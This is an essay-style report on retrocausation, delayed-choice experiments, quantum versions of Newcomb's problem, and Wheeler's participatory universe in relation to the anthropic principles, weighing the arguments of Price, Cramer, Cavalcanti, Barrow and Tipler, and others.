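A photon passes through two polarising cubes, each with two channels on its outer side. Lena sets the angle of the left cube and Rena sets the angle of the right. A photon that enters Lena's cube by one channel leaves it polarised at her chosen angle, and one that enters by the other leaves it polarised at right angles to that. Even if a demon picks the channel, Lena's control limits the polarisation between the cubes to these two angles. With a classical beam she would have no such control, because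 the demon could feed light into both channels at once and adjust the intensities to produce any polarisation.

Now run the process backwards. Rena's cube stands to the outgoing photon as Lena's stands to the incoming one. If the photon leaves by only one channel, then symmetry gives Rena the same control over a polarisation between the cubes, before the photon reaches her. Price needs three premises:

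- Realism: the photon's polarisation between the cubes is a real property.
- Time symmetry: if the theory permits a process, it also permits the reverse process, including the unobserved properties.
- Discreteness: the photon really enters and leaves by one channel only.

In 2017, Matthew Leifer and Matthew Pusey weakened the realism premise. Their version requires only that some real state of the system account for every correlation between its preparation and its measurement, so the polarisation itself need not be real.

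Discreteness is the easiest premise to reject. In the many-worlds interpretation, the photon leaves by both channels, so changing Rena's angle changes the two outgoing amplitudes and need not change the past. The de Broglie-Bohm theory avoids retrocausation in the same way, because its wave leaves by both channels even though its particle leaves by one. Textbook quantum mechanics lacks time symmetry instead, because a measurement collapses the state that follows it, not the state before it. Price accepts these exceptions and does not claim that time symmetry always requires retrocausation. The argument challenges people who want a single real outcome, a time-symmetric reality between measurements, and causes that only work forwards.

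### The transactional account of delayed choice

The transactional interpretation, which the physicist John Cramer developed in the 1980s, applies retrocausation to Wheeler's experiment. A source sends out an "offer wave", which is the ordinary quantum wave function. Each possible absorber responds with a "confirmation wave" that travels back in time and reaches the source at the moment of emission. The source selects one confirmation wave at random, weighted by its strength, and that wave and the offer wave form a transaction that transfers the photon's energy.

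Cramer (2023), in *The Quantum Handshake Explored*, considers a version of Wheeler's experiment with two slits and a screen that the experimenter can lower. The offer wave always passes through both slits. If the screen is up, the confirmation wave returns from it through both slits, so the photon went through both. If the screen is down, a lens behind it sends each confirmation wave back through a single slit, and the photon went through that one. The timing of the decision doesn't matter, because the transaction does not form at any particular time.

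The philosopher Tim Maudlin devised a case where this fails. A source emits a particle left or right with equal probability. Absorber A stands to the right, and absorber B stands behind it on a pivot. If A has not detected the particle by the time it should have arrived, B swings to the left to catch it. B can send a confirmation wave from the left only if the particle has gone left, yet the strength of that wave gives the particle only a 50% probability of going left.

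Louis Marchildon replied in 2006 that if the universe eventually absorbs all radiation, some confirmation wave always arrives from the left. Ruth Kastner gave up the block universe and placed the waves in a realm of possibilities. Maudlin's case needs an absorber whose position depends on what the particle has already done, but the position of Wheeler's screen does not depend on what the photon has done. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the interpretation as a general theory than for its account of Wheeler's experiment.

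### Newcomb's problem

A similar puzzle about present choices and past facts arose in decision theory. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take only the closed box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected the player to take only that box.

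| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists weigh each outcome by its probability given the choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so they take one box.

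Causal decision theorists judge a choice only by what it can cause, and the contents of the closed box are already settled. If the probability that it holds the million is p, taking only the closed box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes and regard the correlation between the choice and the prediction as irrelevant.

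Cavalcanti's *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) describes a case that favours causal decision theory. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking and gives it up because of its correlation with cancer avoids bad news about their genes but does not improve their health.

The essential condition in Newcomb's problem, as Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) point out in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, is that the contents of the box do not causally depend on the player's choice. The predictor need not act before the player. If the contents do causally depend on the choice, causal decision theorists also have a reason to take one box.

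### A bet on the quantum eraser

The mark a signal photon leaves on the screen looks like the money in the closed box, because it is there before anyone chooses. A simple bet, invented for this report, shows where the analogy fails.

Suppose a signal photon has left a mark at one of the three points in the earlier table, with phases 0, π/2 and π, each equally likely. A player who cannot see the mark must choose between erasing the idler's path information and measuring its path. The player wins $900 if the mark is at phase 0.

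An evidential decision theorist asks how likely phase 0 is given each choice of measurement. In the table, 400 of the 1,200 photons are at phase 0 whichever measurement follows, so the probability is 1/3 and the bet is worth $300 either way. A causal decision theorist reasons that the mark is already there, assigns the same probability, and also values the bet at $300, so both are indifferent between the measurements.

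After an erasure, the idler's result is evidence about the mark's phase. A + result raises the probability of phase 0 to 400/600, or 2/3, and a − result lowers it to zero. But each result occurs half the time and the player cannot choose between them, so the average probability of phase 0 is still 1/3. If the prize were paid only for a mark at phase 0 together with a + result, the player would have a reason to erase. Both theorists would accept that reason, because the choice of measurement influences the later idler result in the ordinary way.

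Newcomb's problem requires an earlier record that is correlated with the choice, and the eraser has none. Betting on a hidden property that the choice influences in a retrocausal theory, such as the photon's path, would not help either, because nobody could check who had won.

The published links between delayed choice and Newcomb's problem are indirect. The works that connect quantum mechanics with Newcomb's problem start from Bell correlations or the general possibility of retrocausation, not from Wheeler's experiment or the quantum eraser.

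### Cavalcanti's game

Cavalcanti designed a quantum counterpart of Newcomb's problem that a laboratory could actually run. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, and a game-show host has a matching row in Brisbane. Each box has a red and a green button and releases a marble marked +1 or −1. Alice presses one button on each of her boxes while her friend Charlie presses buttons at random on the others. The host multiplies the numbers from each matching pair and averages the products for each combination of colours:

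F = ⟨a_r b_r⟩ + ⟨a_r b_g⟩ + ⟨a_g b_r⟩ − ⟨a_g b_g⟩.

Here a and b stand for Alice's and Charlie's numbers, and r and g for red and green. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can instead decline to play and take a guaranteed $1,000.

If each box already contained a number for each button, F for one pair would be a_r(b_r + b_g) + a_g(b_r − b_g). One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so F is 2 or −2. When the buttons pressed are independent of the numbers inside, the average of F cannot exceed 2. With entangled particles the average can reach 2√2, about 2.83, and almost everyone who plays wins the million. The host says the boxes predicted the buttons and contained numbers to match.

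Cavalcanti argues that a causal decision theorist must decline. Alice believes that her button cannot affect the numbers already in the boxes or the result on the other side of the world. She therefore averages over the possible contents λ using probabilities that do not vary with her choice:

P(a,b|A,B) = Σ P(λ) P(a|A,λ) P(b|B,λ),

where A and B are the buttons pressed. This is exactly the form of a local hidden-variable model, so her expected F is at most 2. An evidential decision theorist uses the observed correlations and plays.

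Alice's decision depends on what she thinks explains the correlations. If she thinks the cause is a faster-than-light influence or retrocausation, her causal probabilities match the quantum ones and she plays. Cavalcanti holds that they do not match if the explanation is superdeterminism or if the correlations have no cause. He says any nonzero credence ε in those two hypotheses is enough for his argument, because it lowers the expected value of F to at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε), and the host can set the winning threshold above that.

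This last step does not follow. The prize depends on whether F passes the threshold, not on F's average across rival hypotheses, and whichever hypothesis is true applies to all the boxes. If Alice gives 10% credence to the hypotheses with the limit of 2, she should put her chance of winning at about 90%, which is worth far more than $1,000. She would decline only if her credence in them were above 99.9%. To make her decline at 10%, the host would have to raise the safe payment above $900,000.

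In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) use bets whose price can be adjusted in this way. They consider eight hypotheses about entangled particles and argue that under three of them, causal decision theory conflicts with the observed statistics. They extend the argument to anyone who gives some credence to any of the three, but concede that it does not work against the many-worlds interpretation.

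In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017) reply that Bell experiments are not Newcomb problems. They think causal decision theorists should take account of every lawlike dependence in nature, causal or not. They also find Ahmed and Caulton's argument inconsistent, because it is about someone who believes that the two results depend on each other non-causally, but it requires that person to calculate as if the results were independent. They think largely the same objection applies to Cavalcanti.

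The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, which discusses a bet on whether two detectors at different settings will give the same reading. They do so with probability 1/4. A bet on "same" pays $2 and a bet on "different" pays $1, so their expected values are $0.50 and $0.75. Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist will sometimes bet on "same", but he gets this result by having the theorist assume locality, which Bell refuted. With the quantum probabilities, the theorist bets on "different" like everyone else.

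These replies succeed if the correlations have no cause. Superdeterminism is harder for causal decision theorists, because it gives the choice and the results a common cause, as in Newcomb's problem. They can still decline the game and accept the loss, as the philosopher David Lewis accepted it in Newcomb's problem when he said that the riches were reserved for the irrational.

### Influence on the predictor

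Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 14*, reports Price's view that everyone should take one box if backward causation lets the choice affect what the predictor did. Edmonds had long favoured taking both boxes, but changed his mind after conversations with Price, on the grounds that quantum mechanics is at least compatible with backward causation.

Compatibility does not settle the matter, because a theory in which a measurement influences a photon's earlier state gives no reason to think that a player can influence a predictor. Retrocausal theories concern hidden properties that nobody can read in advance, while the closed box holds ordinary money that a friend could see through a glass back. Edmonds also describes the past as "altered", a claim that defenders of retrocausation avoid.

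Price's own argument does not need quantum mechanics. He regards causes as "just means to ends". Someone who wants the million to be in the box can get it there by taking one box, so taking one box counts as the cause. On this view, causation depends on what works for the person choosing. His argument therefore rejects the stipulation in Newcomb's problem that the choice does not affect what is in the box, and causal decision theorists can reply that taking one box is good evidence of the million but does not put it there.

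Price has also argued that causal decision theory fails when people have foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of the future that the future events themselves cause. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defends the theory with cases that distinguish control over one's beliefs from control over the facts. In one case, Santa has already wrapped a toy for one of two children and a lump of coal for the other. One of the children will put a sticker on a gift, and a reliable oracle announces that the gift with the sticker contains the toy. If the child puts the sticker on their own gift, they will have excellent evidence that they have the toy, but in Gallow's analysis this would not affect what Santa wrapped. The oracle's announcement depends on where the sticker ends up, so if the child's gift contains coal, putting the sticker on it would have changed the announcement instead.

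## The participatory universe and the anthropic principle

Wheeler's broadest conclusion, that observers take part in making the universe, rests on an astronomical version of the experiment. In this version, the photon passes a distant galaxy billions of years before anyone decides how to measure it.

### The quasar version

Two points of light known as 0957+561 A and B lie six arcseconds (1/600 of a degree) apart in the sky. By 1980 many astronomers thought they were two images of one quasar, the extremely bright core of a distant galaxy. Another galaxy, about a quarter of the way from Earth to the quasar, bends the light with its gravity. Rays that left the quasar in slightly different directions pass this galaxy about 50,000 light years apart and meet at Earth.

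Wheeler proposed using the two routes as the arms of an interferometer. A telescope would feed each image into an optical fibre, and the fibres would cross in front of two detectors. The experimenter could spend the day deciding whether to put a half-silvered mirror at the crossing. That night, the first photon might take an hour to arrive because a filter would pass only a narrow band of wavelengths.

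Nobody has carried out this experiment. One obstacle is that light takes longer by one route than by the other. For 0957+561 the difference is about 417 days, which astronomers measured by waiting for changes in the brightness of one image to appear in the other. Paul Davies, in *John Archibald Wheeler and the clash of ideas* (2004), recalls Wheeler asking him in 1986, "How do you hold up half the ghost of a photon?" Wheeler's design includes a loop of fibre to hold back the earlier light, but light travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second in glass, so the loop would need to be about 7 trillion kilometres long.

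*Quantum Uncertainty Considerations for Gravitational Lens Interferometry* (2008) suggests replacing the loop with an extremely narrow radio filter. The more precisely a filter fixes a photon's frequency, the less precise its arrival time becomes, until the delay no longer shows which route the photon took. For a delay of 417 days, the filter's bandwidth would have to be less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ hertz, and a filter that narrow would take more than a year to respond.

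The size of the quasar is a further problem, because light from different parts of it produces fringes in different positions, which blur together. The two routes leave the quasar about 1/100,000 of a radian apart, so by a rough calculation a source of visible light would have to be only a few centimetres wide to give clear fringes. The bright region of a quasar is billions of kilometres wide. *Detection of Gravitational Lenses and Measurement of Time Delays* cites a 1985 calculation by Schneider and Schmid-Burgk that puts the effect far beyond detection for lenses of practical interest, although later work found much better coherence when the lens is a pair of stars.

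A quasar also emits thermal light, which leaves open the classical-wave explanation that Jacques and colleagues ruled out with their diamond single-photon source. *Proof-of-Concept Experiments for Quantum Physics in Space* points out that such a source can't be placed on the far side of a galaxy.

Physicists have looked for more practical ways to enlarge the experiment. A 2017 test used satellite links to extend it over thousands of kilometres. *Astronomical random numbers for quantum foundations experiments* (2017) proposes reversing the roles, so that light from a quasar sets the second beam splitter of a tabletop interferometer while a laboratory source supplies the single photons. The choice would then depend on an event billions of years before the experiment.

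Even a perfect run of Wheeler's version would record only detector clicks at the end, as the laboratory version does. The greater distance would mean a longer wait, with still no earlier record. Ma and colleagues note that the choice may even be space-like separated from the photon's emission, depending on how much the thin matter between galaxies slows the light.

### From one photon to the universe

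Wheeler asserted that the late choice of measurement settles what anyone has a right to say about the old photon's past. He then extended this to the past in general, which he said exists only insofar as the present contains records of it. He compared reality to a few "iron posts of observation", with imagination and theory filling the gaps between them like papier-mâché. He also asserted that physicists can no longer maintain that the world exists "out there" independently of us.

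Even if a photon has no definite route, the delayed-choice experiment does not show that everything without a record is indefinite. To reach that conclusion, Wheeler needs the further premise that a fact exists only if some record fixes it. This premise is false in both the de Broglie-Bohm theory and the many-worlds interpretation, which predict the same detector clicks as standard quantum mechanics.

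Wheeler then asked whether, if every registration is an elementary "act of creation", the universe needs anything else to bring it into being. He wondered whether "big bang" might be shorthand for the combined effect of billions upon billions of registrations, and whether space, time and the laws of physics might arise from them. He answered that physicists were "about as far as we can be today" from knowing enough to say.

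Wheeler drew the participatory universe as a large letter U with an eye at the top of one arm, looking across at the other. In the drawing, the universe starts small, expands and eventually produces observers, whose observations give "tangible reality" to its earliest days. He called this a self-excited circuit and said it would have to be rejected if it could not account for the laws of physics. He suggested two tests. Someone should be able to derive quantum theory from the requirement that everything have a way to come into being, and every law of physics should turn out to be statistical and approximate when pushed to extremes.

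Wheeler used a version of twenty questions to explain what observers contribute. One guest leaves the room and returns believing that the others have agreed on a word, but they have not. Each person can answer yes or no as they like, provided they have in mind some word that fits their own answer and all the earlier ones. The answers come more and more slowly, until the guest asks whether the word is "cloud" and is told yes.

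The guest chose the questions and their order, and different questions would have led to a different word, but the guest could not choose the answers. Wheeler said that an experimenter likewise chooses what to measure but not the result. He also compared the rule that every answer must fit the earlier ones to the consistency of observations in physics, which different people can check and communicate.

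The game makes it easy to imagine how questioning could bring a fact into being. It doesn't show how the present could influence the past, since each answer limits the later ones and no later question changes an earlier answer. The corresponding claim about the quasar experiment is that the photon's route was never settled, and interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on whether this is true.

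### The anthropic principles

Wheeler's idea became part of a separate debate about why the universe is suitable for life. The cosmologist Brandon Carter introduced the weak and strong anthropic principles in 1974. The weak principle holds that what we observe is restricted by the conditions our existence requires. We should not be surprised, for example, to find ourselves on a planet with liquid water, even if most planets have none. The strong principle holds that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage.

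John Barrow and Frank Tipler (1986), in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, illustrate the weak principle with a coincidence that Paul Dirac noticed in the 1930s. The strength of gravity between two protons can be written as

α = Gm²/hc,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, m the proton's mass, h Planck's constant and c the speed of light. This is about 10⁻³⁹. Ignoring numerical factors, the number of protons and neutrons in the observable universe at age t is

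N = c³t/Gm.

N is now about 10⁷⁹, roughly 1/α². Because N grows with time, Dirac thought G must be weakening so that 1/α² grows at the same rate.

Robert Dicke gave a simpler explanation. Life needs stars that are still shining, as well as elements such as carbon, which stars make and scatter when they die. Observers should therefore expect the universe to be about as old as the lifetime of a typical star, which is roughly h/(αmc²). Substituting this for t gives N = 1/α². Dirac's coincidence holds when observers are likely to exist, with no change in G and no influence from their observations.

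### Barrow and Tipler's participatory principle

Barrow and Tipler list three readings of the strong anthropic principle: that the universe was designed to produce observers, that our universe requires the existence of many others, and that "Observers are necessary to bring the Universe into being." They call the last of these the participatory anthropic principle, a name they credit to Wheeler. The underlying idea is also Wheeler's, but Barrow and Tipler devised the classification.

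Barrow and Tipler also add their own final anthropic principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. This principle concerns the future of intelligence, whereas the participatory principle concerns how the universe comes to exist.

Delayed choice comes into Barrow and Tipler's discussion of what makes a quantum measurement produce a single result. If an observer collapses a system's state by looking at it, the observer and the system together form a larger quantum system, which seems to need a second observer to collapse it, and so on without end. They consider five possible solutions: only one mind exists, any conscious being can cause collapse, a community of such beings causes it jointly, an Ultimate Observer causes it, or collapse never happens.

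They use delayed choice to illustrate the Copenhagen view that some properties are "latent" until an observation makes them actual. In their example, two electrons have entangled spins, and the experimenter decides which component of spin to measure long after the electrons have separated. The observation, rather than the earlier interaction, therefore appears to determine the spin.

They then speculate that because an electron's mass may depend on events in the early universe, it may also depend on observation, as may every other property. They concede that people can bring about only very small-scale properties, such as an electron's spin, and ask whether the rest might require beings "more conscious" than us. This leads them to an Ultimate Observer at the end of time, whose final observation would make the whole history of the universe actual. They call the scenario "admittedly very vague".

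Barrow and Tipler do not endorse it. They describe the strong and final principles as quite speculative and warn readers not to infer their own views from the possibilities they explore. Martin Gardner, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, quotes them as suggesting that the many-worlds interpretation may eventually replace the Copenhagen one. The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse for an Ultimate Observer to cause.

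### Who counts as an observer

In his May 1986 review, Gardner, a writer on mathematics and science, took Wheeler to mean that no universe fully exists unless it contains conscious observers, and asked which minds would be enough. Einstein had said he could not believe that the moon's reality depended on a mouse looking at it. Gardner asked why a bee would not be enough if a mouse was.

This is a good objection to any theory in which consciousness causes collapse, including the ones Barrow and Tipler explore. It does not apply to the position Wheeler took in *Law Without Law*, where he warned that consciousness "has nothing whatsoever to do with the quantum process". Wheeler's position depends on registration, which a photodetector or a grain of photographic emulsion can perform. Gardner's best-known joke, the "Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle", was about Barrow and Tipler's final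 anthropic principle, not Wheeler's participatory one. Gardner also wrote that Barrow and Tipler admitted the weak principle was a trivial tautology, but they denied that it was powerless. They argued that it could have counted against the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and nothing ties its rate of expansion to the lifetimes of stars.

Wheeler's warning creates a different difficulty for the participatory principle. Tim Folger's *Does the Universe Exist if We're Not Looking?* describes Wheeler's example of a particle that leaves a trail of disrupted atoms in underground mica. The mica turns a possibility into a fact without anybody seeing it. A lifeless universe could contain any number of such registrations, so they give no reason to think living observers are necessary. The principle may survive if mica counts as an observer, but it would then no longer be anthropic.

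One reply is that a registration must also mean something to someone. According to Davies, Wheeler came to hold that an atom's decay becomes an objective event only when a community of physicists can interpret the click of a Geiger counter and conclude that the atom has decayed. This makes living observers necessary again, but only by adding a premise about meaning that no delayed-choice experiment tests. In *Law Without Law*, Wheeler had treated meaning as separate from the quantum phenomenon.

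The physicist Andrei Linde, whom Folger also interviewed, likewise rejects the mica example. He argues that a recording device cannot be an observer because somebody has to read the recording. He also says he cannot make sense of a universe without observers. However, people can make sense of an event later without having been present, as geologists do when they read old trails in mica.

Wheeler's remarks were not always consistent. John Horgan's *Do Our Questions Create the World?* quotes him as saying in 1985 that he took "100 percent seriously" the idea that the world is a figment of the imagination. Horgan reads the participatory universe as requiring consciousness, and asks where mind was when the universe was born. Gardner and Horgan had some basis for their reading, but the warning in *Law Without Law* is clearer and more fully argued.

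### Answers, records and the large-scale past

The experimenter's lack of control over results also limits what participation could achieve. In Wheeler's example, a million photons pass through an open interferometer. Half a million, give or take 500, will reach each detector, but nobody can predict where any one photon will go. Since observers cannot choose the result for even one photon, they cannot choose a past in which stars form and life evolves.

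Wheeler accepted the randomness and tried to build on it. He thought regular laws might emerge from huge numbers of lawless events, much as the steady pressure of a gas emerges from random molecular collisions. But the 50:50 split in his example comes from the laws of quantum mechanics, which the proposal is supposed to explain. Davies mentions Lucien Hardy's attempt to derive quantum mechanics from formal axioms, which addresses Wheeler's question of why the world is quantum mechanical. Such a derivation would pass Wheeler's own test only if the axioms followed from the need for a universe to come into being.

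Large past events raise another problem, which Wheeler himself discussed. A dab of paint in a gallery might send 50,000 photons a second into a visitor's eye, with random variation of only about 224 photons. The visitor sees a steady colour, and touching the frame in the dark gives further evidence of the painting. Similarly, someone who finds a fallen tree can examine the broken ground and any sound recordings. Wheeler concluded that with so many quanta, the act of observation "can hardly be said to influence the event observed".

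This conclusion applies to Wheeler's own experiment. The quasar and the lensing galaxy are large objects that have left many records, and the experiment assumes that they exist. The experimenter's choice concerns only the route of one photon. Extending the claim to the galaxy's history would require an argument that the galaxy's past was also unsettled, but Wheeler's discussion of the tree suggests that it was settled.

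Wheeler replied that large events consist of elementary ones, so the past is solid because many registrations make it up. That may be true, but most of those registrations happened long ago in rock, gas and dust, which leaves very little for a later observer to decide.

In *Extending Wheeler's Participatory Universe*, Gregory O'Grady argues that more of the past is unsettled. O'Grady counts any physical system that keeps an irreversible record as an observer, but denies that every interaction with the surroundings makes such a record. On this view, the history of light from the early universe remains undefined until a detector registers it. Cosmologists normally hold that interactions with other matter had already removed any observable interference between alternative histories of that light. O'Grady accepts this physics and disputes only whether those interactions count as measurements.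 The proposal therefore depends on a strict definition of measurement. Wheeler never found a precise one, and admitted that physicists had no formula for how much amplification makes a record irreversible.

### Constants and laws

The strong anthropic principle is usually about the constants of nature, such as the strength of gravity. In his foreword to Barrow and Tipler's book, Wheeler wrote that a change of a few percent in some of these constants would have prevented humans from existing. But in a delayed-choice experiment, the experimenter's choice of whether to insert the second beam splitter has no effect on any of these constants, including the proton's mass and the speed of light.

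Wheeler could answer that the laws are not eternal. He had long argued that the big bang and the collapse of matter inside black holes mark limits beyond which no known law applies, and he hoped that laws would turn out to be products of registration. This would connect observers to the constants, but it assumes the conclusion of the participatory argument and so cannot support that argument.

The weak anthropic principle explains why we find ourselves in a habitable place and time without invoking observer participation. If many universes exist with different constants, it also explains why we observe constants that permit life. It does not explain why any universe exists. Wheeler's defenders can fairly say that he was asking that deeper question, but the weak principle's failure to answer it is not evidence for participation.

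### Later uses of delayed choice

In 2006 Stephen Hawking and Thomas Hertog proposed a "top-down" cosmology that also reasons from the present to the past. Cosmologists usually choose an initial state and calculate forwards. Hawking and Hertog instead start with features of the universe today and calculate which histories could have led to them. The aim is a conditional probability:

P(history | present) = P(history and present)/P(present).

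The calculation uses Richard Feynman's method of adding amplitudes for all possible histories, together with Hawking's earlier proposal about how the universe began. It does not depend on a delayed-choice experiment. Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow later used the quasar version of Wheeler's experiment in *The Grand Design* (2010) to illustrate the idea that the past has no single definite history.

In top-down cosmology, as in Wheeler's view, the histories worth considering depend on what someone observes now. The observed feature can be, for example, that space has three large dimensions, with no mention of life or consciousness. Selecting histories this way resembles sorting the marks in the quantum eraser by the idler results. The further claim that observers create those histories would need an argument about what exists before observation, which the formula does not provide.

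In the 2004 essay, Davies wrote that delayed choice "seems like retrocausation" but is not, because nobody can use it to send information into the past or control an earlier event. Davies interpreted the participatory universe as a claim that past states are "less than real", meaning that particles lacked definite positions and motions, not that nothing existed.

In *The Goldilocks Enigma* (2006), Davies suggested that the laws of physics might have been slightly indefinite in the early universe, and that later observers could have helped make them definite. Observers would then have helped produce laws suitable for life, a role that top-down cosmology does not require. The proposal also extends delayed choice from a photon's properties to the laws that govern the photon. All delayed-choice experiments so far have relied on the assumption that those laws stay the same from the photon's emission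 to its detection.
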